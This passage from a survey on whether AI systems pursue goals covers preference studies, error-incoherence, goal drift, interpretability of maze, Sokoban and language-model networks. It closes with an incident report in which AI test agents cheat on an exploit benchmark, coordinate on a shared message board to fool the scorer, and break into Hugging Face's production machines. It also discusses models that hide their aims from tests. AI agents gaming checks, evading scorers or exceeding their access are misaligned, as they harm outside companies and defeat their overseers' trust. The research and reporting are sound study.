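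The order of the options sometimes mattered. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" expresses indifference, and treating such answers as a 50–50 split improved the fit of the utilities. But the model might instead have a preferential gap, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. An extra dollar would lead an indifferent model to prefer the money but wouldn't close a gap, so a model that kept answering "A" over a wide range of sums would probably have a gap. A test that accepts only "A" or "B" can make preferences look more complete than they are.

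Changing what the question implied had a much larger effect than changing its style. The original question didn't make clear that choosing one outcome meant giving up the other. One critic suspected that models were judging which piece of news they would rather hear, and reran the experiment with both consequences spelled out. For example, one option was now that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other was that 600 Christians die and 500 Muslims are saved. In the critic's runs, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life the same as 6.2 American lives under the original wording, but only 1.7 under the new wording. For atheist and Christian lives, the ratio fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

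The order of the groups stayed the same, but the strength of the preferences changed, and strength matters for predicting whether a model would sacrifice several lives for one. Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news, so different wording could reasonably produce different utilities. He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering also brought the ratios much closer to one.

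The same critic questioned whether GPT-4o's apparently selfish answers referred to GPT-4o itself. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini placed much more value on years of healthy life for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant. The model may not have interpreted "you" on its own as referring to itself.

### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) later tested whether one ranking plus random noise can account for the inconsistencies that remain. Seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, compared every pair in sets of 50 items. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

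If a model has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every item, its choices should satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, if it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than A and B. All seven models violated this condition more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and option order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

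This result, which Chawla and colleagues present as evidence against the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, is partly compatible with that model. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, and unequal variances can break strong stochastic transitivity without changing the ranking. If C ranks below B but is a vague outcome with a very large variance, a model might almost always pick A over B and yet pick A over C only slightly more than half the time. Full cycles like the one with the athlete are a problem for both accounts, because no single set of average utilities can produce them. Such cycles may be rarer among outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids than among 50 similar people, since most pairs of very different outcomes are easy to rank.

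Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings, just as a group of consistent voters can produce a circular majority. This account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the sacrifice questions, GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had about four rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had only one. But OLMo 3 7B behaved as if it had nearly five when answering questions about city populations, which have only one correct order. Several rankings therefore needn't reflect several sets of values, since a model could also be using different rules of thumb on different occasions. Chawla and colleagues stress that their account describes only behaviour, not mechanisms inside the models.

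### Whether models work for what they prefer

In the sense used here, a consistent ranking counts as a goal only if the system chooses its actions to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do this, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the method from *Utility Engineering* with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which replicated the original finding of consistent preferences on newer models.

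The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese, all framed as competition entries. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the task and low in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which was which.

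Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when prompted to. Pieces won 76.8% of the time when the prompt included a plea about the importance of the competition and of doing well, and 61.2% of the time when it called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled". The models also wrote somewhat worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore the prize entirely.

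In three of the four subject areas, both prizes saved lives, so a model might have treated them as equally worth working for. But the writing was no better when the prize was a preferred outcome than when there was no prize. Unlike the rats in the devaluation experiments, the models worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked higher. The result shows that consistent answers aren't enough to establish that a model is pursuing what it ranks highly, though its preferences may still affect larger decisions, such as which of two plans to carry out.

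### From a survey to a measure of error

The research on inconsistent mistakes grew out of a survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), he questioned the assumption that a very intelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue one objective. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherently they behave. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

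The ranking may reflect the people who did it more than it reflects intelligence. One critic pointed out that simple behaviour is easier to describe as optimising something. For example, a ball rolling downhill can be described as minimising its potential energy. Humans may behave less consistently than balls and worms, but they build roads and helicopters. A system that is good enough at achieving outcomes can be dangerous even if it looks disorganised.

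Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its answers vary but their average is right.

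For example, on a multiple-choice question with four options, each answer can be a list of four numbers, so that B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the right answer, D, is (0, 0, 0, 1). The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between the model's list and the right one. A model that always answers B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. Its average answer is also B, so all of the error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

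A second model never answers D either, but splits its answers evenly between A, B and C. Each answer still has an error of 2. The average answer is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), so the squared bias is 3 × (1/3)² + 1² = 4/3. The squared distance between any single answer and the average is (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3, which is the variance. The error-incoherence is therefore 2/3 divided by 2, or 1/3, so this model is less consistent than the first, though its error is the same.

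The table adds two models that are nearly always right.

| Answers (D is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| D 99% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.990 |
| D 99% of the time, otherwise A, B or C at random | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.993 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version based on logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same general patterns with Brier scores.

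### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software from SWE-bench, where two different repairs counted as the same result if they passed the same automatic checks.

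When the researchers sorted questions by how long models spent reasoning about them, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. The researchers also compared longer-than-median and shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had clearly higher error-incoherence. A critic has suggested that the pattern comes partly from the questions, because a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long argument can support almost any of them.

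The effect of model size depended on difficulty. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence went down. On the hardest, variance fell more slowly, so error-incoherence went up, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. These results are better evidence that size doesn't reliably remove inconsistent errors than that it makes them worse.

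The clearest increase with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, moving a fixed distance at each step. Each trained network then had to descend the surface by predicting one step at a time. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably. According to the critical blog post, the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of skill, not from pursuing some other goal, so the experiment reveals little about how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

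Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged. For example, if a model gives the correct answer, D, 90% of the time and B otherwise, its squared bias is 0.02 and its variance is 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.018 and the error-incoherence to about 0.47. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced inconsistency slightly, except with Sonnet 4. But an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one before trying again.

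### What inconsistent errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. A blog post accompanying the paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

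The experiments don't directly show that a model with inconsistent errors lacks a goal, because a system can have a fixed goal and still make varied mistakes. A chess player who always wants to win may lose one game by overlooking a knight and the next by running out of time. Conversely, a model that repeatedly chooses the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a misconception, not a hidden goal. Everitt and colleagues designed their block-building tests to separate ability from motivation, but error-incoherence combines the two.

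The measure does even worse with failures that are rare but consistent. Suppose that B in the table stands for the model copying itself to another computer, while A and C are harmless mistakes. The model that errs 1% of the time, always by choosing B, has an error-incoherence of 0.990, and the one that errs equally often but at random has 0.993. The difference between the two models could be enormous for safety, but it barely changes the score, because both vary between a right answer and a wrong one.

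With the logarithmic version, the two can become indistinguishable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that when each attempt is recorded as a single choice and the most frequent answer is right, almost all of the error counts as variance, even if the model rarely gives a different answer. This criticism applies less strongly to Hägele and colleagues' results for the frontier models, because they asked those models to give probabilities for the options instead.

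The critical blog post also objects that the paper largely ignores the possibility that a system hides its aims. Such a system might behave well on every test and pursue another goal only when it expected not to be caught. Its few mistakes could be entirely random, and repeating the tests would reveal nothing about the goal.

Sohl-Dickstein replied to critics that the research addresses a narrower question, which is whether a very powerful but imperfect model fails because it pursues the wrong outcome or because it doesn't pursue any outcome consistently. One of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. In the paper, however, Hägele and colleagues also expect that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias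 will dominate as models improve, because more capable models will pursue that mistaken objective more accurately.

They also argue that very few possible systems that change over time steer towards a fixed objective, so nobody should expect an AI to do so without considerable effort. The blog post answers that language models produce grammatical English, even though very few possible systems do. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are putting great effort into training models to complete long tasks.

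### How both results can be true

Mazeika and colleagues' main measure of fit removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues study. The measure combines the repeated answers to each question and scores only whether the utilities predict the more frequent one. A model that picked its preferred outcome only 60% of the time in every pair could therefore get a perfect score. Users normally get a single answer, so they would find this model quite unpredictable.

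The two studies also used different tasks. In Mazeika and colleagues' main experiments, models chose between options such as a kayak and an asteroid by answering with one letter and no reasoning. Larger models made these choices more decisively, which matches the finding that larger models become more consistent on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues found most of the inconsistency in long attempts at hard problems, which those experiments didn't cover. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be erratic when it tries to bring one of them about.

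Neither project included the leading models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026. Zhou and Ackerman's replication covered newer models, but most were open-weight, and it concerned preferences rather than errors. It remains uncertain whether error-incoherence also rises with longer reasoning in the strongest current systems.

### Goal drift over long tasks

Testing whether an agent keeps a goal over a long task is more relevant to how far goals explain its behaviour than testing whether it repeats an answer. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. They gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, or had them pursue another goal for a while as a means to the first. The agents worked from records that were sometimes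 more than 100,000 tokens long. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal.

Drift differs from random error. An agent that abandoned its instructions in the same way on every run would have an error-incoherence of 0, because it would always make the same mistake, but it wouldn't have kept to one goal in any run. Consistency between attempts is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping to one goal throughout an attempt.

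More recent agents seem to resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents trade shares to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. The newer agents kept to this goal well when pushed towards another one. But when they took over the task with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued in the same direction instead of returning to their instructions.

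Agents can also fail at long tasks without having any competing goal. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a repetitive "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. These failures don't become clearly more likely as the model's working memory fills up, so running out of memory is probably not the main cause.

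More reliable agents would be more useful but not necessarily safer. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' tendency to drift from their goals currently limits the danger from deceptive ones, because drift makes a long deception hard to sustain. Training that removed drift would help an agent keep to its user's goal, but it would also help an agent with a harmful goal of its own to keep pursuing it.

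## Evidence from inside trained networks

Behaviour alone may not distinguish the mouse that follows a smell from the one that represents the cheese, so some researchers look for goals inside the system. This is easier with neural networks than with real mice, because researchers can record every number inside a network and change any of them, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

### Probing and intervention

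*Probing* means training a small, separate classifier to read some fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a maze-solving network registers where the cheese is, a researcher could record its activations in thousands of mazes, label each record with the position of the cheese, and train the classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*, which gives each possible answer *k* a score:

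score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a list of weights for that answer. For each answer, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. They can also train the same probe on the network's raw input and check that it does worse.

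A probe can decode information from a network even if the network doesn't use it. Similarly, a listener can estimate a car's speed from the pitch of its engine, but muffling the sound wouldn't slow the car down.

To find out which activations cause a behaviour, researchers have to change them and see whether the behaviour changes too. They can set activations to zero, copy them from a run on a different input (*activation patching*), or add numbers that push towards a particular answer (*steering*). For example, suppose a network in a maze with cheese on the right turns left when it is given activations from a maze with cheese on the left. Those activations help to cause the turn. A crude change might alter behaviour simply by breaking the network, so a good experiment compares each change with random changes of a similar size.

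### A network that seeks cheese or a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Alexander Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorem, applied these methods to an artificial version of the mouse. They studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that another group, led by Lauro Langosco, had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues something other than what its designers intended.

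Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, which eliminates nearly two-fifths of the errors. Its only inputs were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the path length through the maze from the separation point to the cheese.

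The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. A planner that only minimized steps would ignore this distance, because the network can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, and that the network has several context-dependent goals. In their blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they warn that even "cheese plus corner" is too simple a description. They had at first dismissed mazes that didn't fit it as exceptions, and later decided this was a mistake.

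The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the position of the high values matched the cheese's location. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the separation point in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

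Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a new part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

It isn't clear that these edits changed a goal. Altering a traveller's map can change where the traveller goes without changing what the traveller wants, and the 11 channels may be more like the map. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without cheese. Removing this vector made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but they report that it often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting the cheese at all.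 Adding the vector didn't make the network more likely to go for the cheese. An edit that made the network avoid the cheese while still detecting its location would be better evidence that researchers had found the goal.

The experiment is stronger evidence against a single fixed objective. The network earned its reward only by reaching the cheese, so heading for the corner helped in training but was never enough by itself. The network kept heading there even when this no longer led to cheese, much as the rats with long training kept pressing the lever. A rule about distances predicts the network's choices better than assuming that it always pursues cheese, although an observer could still combine everything into one complicated goal.

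### Plans in a box-pushing game

The maze network reacts afresh to each picture of the maze, but other networks work out a route before they move. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes on to targets and can never pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. The network does several rounds of computation before each move, and it solves more levels when it has extra time at the start. This looks like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

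In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way a box would next leave it, if one ever did. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both kinds of probe predicted far better when given the network's activations than when given the board alone.

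When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when one turned out to be blocked, a longer one sometimes replaced it. Making the network wait for five moves improved the accuracy of the predictions. Routes formed even when the researchers removed the player from the board.

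To test whether the routes caused the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and steered the network towards the long one. Steering the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of a similar size. For boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%. The network also began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when the probes began to work well.

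Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store the route directly. For instance, a high value at a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier rounds cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 of the route channels at random cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

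The network's weights build a route as follows:

1. Boxes and targets activate the squares next to them.
2. At each round, the route extends by a square or so, usually straight on and sometimes round a corner.
3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase the part that leads to a dead end.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

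Understanding this mechanism allowed the researchers to improve the network without retraining it. It had learned on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

The network usually chooses short routes, although the channels that store a route don't record its length. A short route usually wins because it connects the box to the target first, and its rivals then die out. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so an observer might conclude that the network wants to finish quickly. An observer who assumed this goal would have predicted the wrong choice in that experiment, although the goal fits the network's ordinary play well. Some of the network's other tendencies serve no goal. For example, when two routes are equally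 good, a slight difference between weights can settle the choice.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence that it plans is very good, because the results of several kinds of intervention agree with an account of how the weights work. But its goal is narrow. The weights start routes at boxes and targets, and nothing in the network could represent a different aim or a plan that continues into the next level. The researchers analysed one network closely and found the main parts of the mechanism in four others. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

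### A language model in a grid world

Language models are harder to study this way because they are much larger and learn from text about almost everything. Arghal and colleagues tried it with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid drawn in text, with letters marking its position and the goal, and symbols for walls and open squares. They asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floors to mazes with only one route to the goal.

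The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers also reflected the grids, rotated them, swapped their rows and columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the model responds to the task rather than to accidental features of the grid. But their test could miss a tendency to move right. A model with this tendency would do better when the goal was on the right and worse on the mirror image, and if goals lay on each side equally often, these effects would cancel out in the averages. Comparing the model's individual moves on each grid and its mirror image would detect the tendency better.

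The researchers tested what information the model's activations held about the grid by training probes on them just before the model began to reason. Given a pair of coordinates, a probe classified that square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time, rising to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps usually included the goal but often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal too, and they left out many walls. The probe's best guess at the position of the agent or the goal was still less than two squares off on average.

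The decoded maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. If the model represents the goal in slightly the wrong place, a bad move could be a sensible move towards that place. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, since on open ground two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to the goal. In the densest mazes, where only one move is right, the figure was 37.4%.

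The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, with 82.5% of moves right on the maps and about 87% on the real grid. The fit improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and goal, but allowing more possibilities usually improves fit. So the maps probably capture part of what the model represents, but they aren't a reliable record of its beliefs.

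### How reasoning changes the maps and plans

After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to read. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict up to ten moves at once, so that it couldn't use its early guesses to help with later ones. This probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards.

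For longer sequences the order reversed. When the probe had to predict the first five moves correctly, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning, although it succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but this is easy to beat because real routes often go straight on for several squares. Larger probes didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself. The researchers think reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards the move it is about to make.

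The researchers tried to change the model's behaviour through these activations and mostly failed. They prepared pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right on both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the points in the text where the probes had worked. Copying every layer at once always changed the move if they did it at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

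This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments. Copying all the activations for the text of a grid is close to showing the model the other grid, so we would expect the move to change. The maps may still play a part despite the failure with single layers, because the model may spread the same information over many layers. But nobody has shown that the particular maps and plans the probes recovered guide what the model does.

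### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also added objects to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. Fetching a key to open a door is a simple case of pursuing one thing as a means to another.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. About 97% of its moves were the best available, and 75% of the rest were towards the key, so these detours made up only about one move in fifty.

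In another version, two routes to the goal were equally short and one of them had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would take each route about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs on the same grids without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, this difference in success rate could easily be due to chance.

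One explanation is that the model has a second goal of collecting keys. But on the grid with two routes, it left the key behind in a third of the runs, which is odd if it had such a goal, because it could have collected the key without taking extra steps. It also ignored the key in 83% of runs on the grid without a door. A weak goal that the instruction to take as few steps as possible usually overrides could fit both results, but a weak enough goal could fit almost any result.

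Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that this association isn't always suppressed when it conflicts with the task. That would make going for the key more like a habit than a goal. The instructions may also have distracted the model, because they explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one. A model that used only part of these instructions might act as if it needed the key.

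The devaluation experiments on rats suggest how to decide between these explanations. Researchers could tell the model that the key is worthless or that picking it up uses ten moves. If collecting keys is a goal, the model should then collect fewer, whereas a habit should change less. They could also call the key a "stone", which should remove any association with games, or delete the sentences about doors. Until someone tries this, a habit or a distraction seems more likely than a second goal, because the effect is small and the model had an obvious reason to associate keys with success. Whichever explanation is right, the instructed goal doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour.

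### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In an example from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could start the line and look for a rhyme when it got to the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

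Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated those for a different word, the line ended differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect. So the model had begun to prepare the ending at the line break, and this preparation influenced the words that followed. The finding concerns one model, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations apply only to the prompts that the researchers examined.

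*What's the plan?* (2026) returns to the question with simpler methods and reports steering experiments on many open-weight models. Steering could change a model's rhyme and, in a separate task, its answer to a question. In most of the models, which had up to 30 billion parameters, steering worked best at the last word of the first line, not at the line break.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui probed and intervened on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three families, and worked better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three families plan at the line break.

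These results are compatible if most models store information about the rhyme at the end of the first line and retrieve it when needed. Changing that information would change the rhyme whether the model used it to prepare the whole second line, which would be planning, or only to choose the last word, which would not. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the words in the middle of the second line also change to suit the new ending.

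A model can plan a rhyme without having a goal outside the text. Human poets prepare their rhymes, so a model that anticipates the rhyming word will predict the words leading up to it more accurately. Training to predict text could therefore produce this kind of planning even in a system whose outputs were never selected for their effects on the world.

### Goals within a task and across tasks

The experiments above found what a system uses to complete a single task: the position of some cheese, a route for a box, the next few moves, the end of a line. The argument about instrumental convergence depends on a goal that still matters after the task ends.

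This distinction hardly arises for the maze and Sokoban networks, because each has only one kind of task. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, received its goal in the prompt. We can't infer from its representation of the goal square's location what it would pursue in a conversation about something else. The attraction to keys is more likely to persist, since it probably came from training and not from the task. Even so, the model could tend to move towards keys in many games without ever planning to obtain one.

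To find a lasting goal, researchers would need to identify activations that matter in several unrelated tasks and show that changing them shifts behaviour in all of these tasks towards the same outcome. If a model secretly favoured one company, for example, the same change might affect which supplier it recommended, how it summarised a lawsuit and which bugs it fixed first. If each effect needed a different change, separate habits would be a more natural explanation. Even a single change could have all three effects just by making the model more positive about the company, so researchers would also have to check that the model adapts when a different action becomes the best way to help the company.

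Unknown goals are harder to find because a probe needs labels. Bush and colleagues could label each square because they knew the rules of Sokoban and could see where the boxes went, but researchers have no such labels for a goal they haven't thought of. Xu and Rivera's classifier doesn't require researchers to name a particular goal, but it isn't clear that it detected goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal, so a method that works on one model may miss the goal in another.

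For the same reasons, a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no lasting goal. Mini and colleagues missed some of the machinery that tracked cheese in a network of only 3.5 million parameters, and changing single layers of GPT-OSS-20B had no effect even on a task the model was plainly carrying out. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured might be a more promising starting point, because they provide labels. Researchers could look for activations that match a model's ranking of outcomes and see whether altering them changes its decisions as well as its answers. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions would be a demanding test, since the models worked no harder for the prizes they had ranked higher.

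## What incidents with AI agents show about goals

Experiments on goals mostly use artificial tasks, such as stacking imaginary blocks, where little depends on the result. Incident reports describe what AI systems did when their actions could harm real companies. These incidents are more realistic than the experiments, but nobody varied one condition at a time, and the public often knows only what the developer chooses to publish. In an unusually well-documented case from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

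### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent here is one run of a language model that can use tools such as a command line. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software through one specified security flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a secret code, called a flag, that it should be able to get only by breaking in. The agents were supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet.

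OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on August 26, 2026. The same day, an outside team published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the records of about 1,300 agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates risks from advanced AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

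Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, some of them found that they could leave one another messages on a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and about 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Within hours they had worked out the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of the activity on the board over the next two days was aimed at fooling this check.

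That project led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. After one agent posted a way in on July 11, hundreds of others joined the attack. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out, agents had run their own commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 700 agents took part and about 500 other users of the board did not. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. Few of the 500 seem to have refused. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in, so many of the 500 had probably stopped running by then. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

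### What the agents were looking for

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked. They had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

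| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
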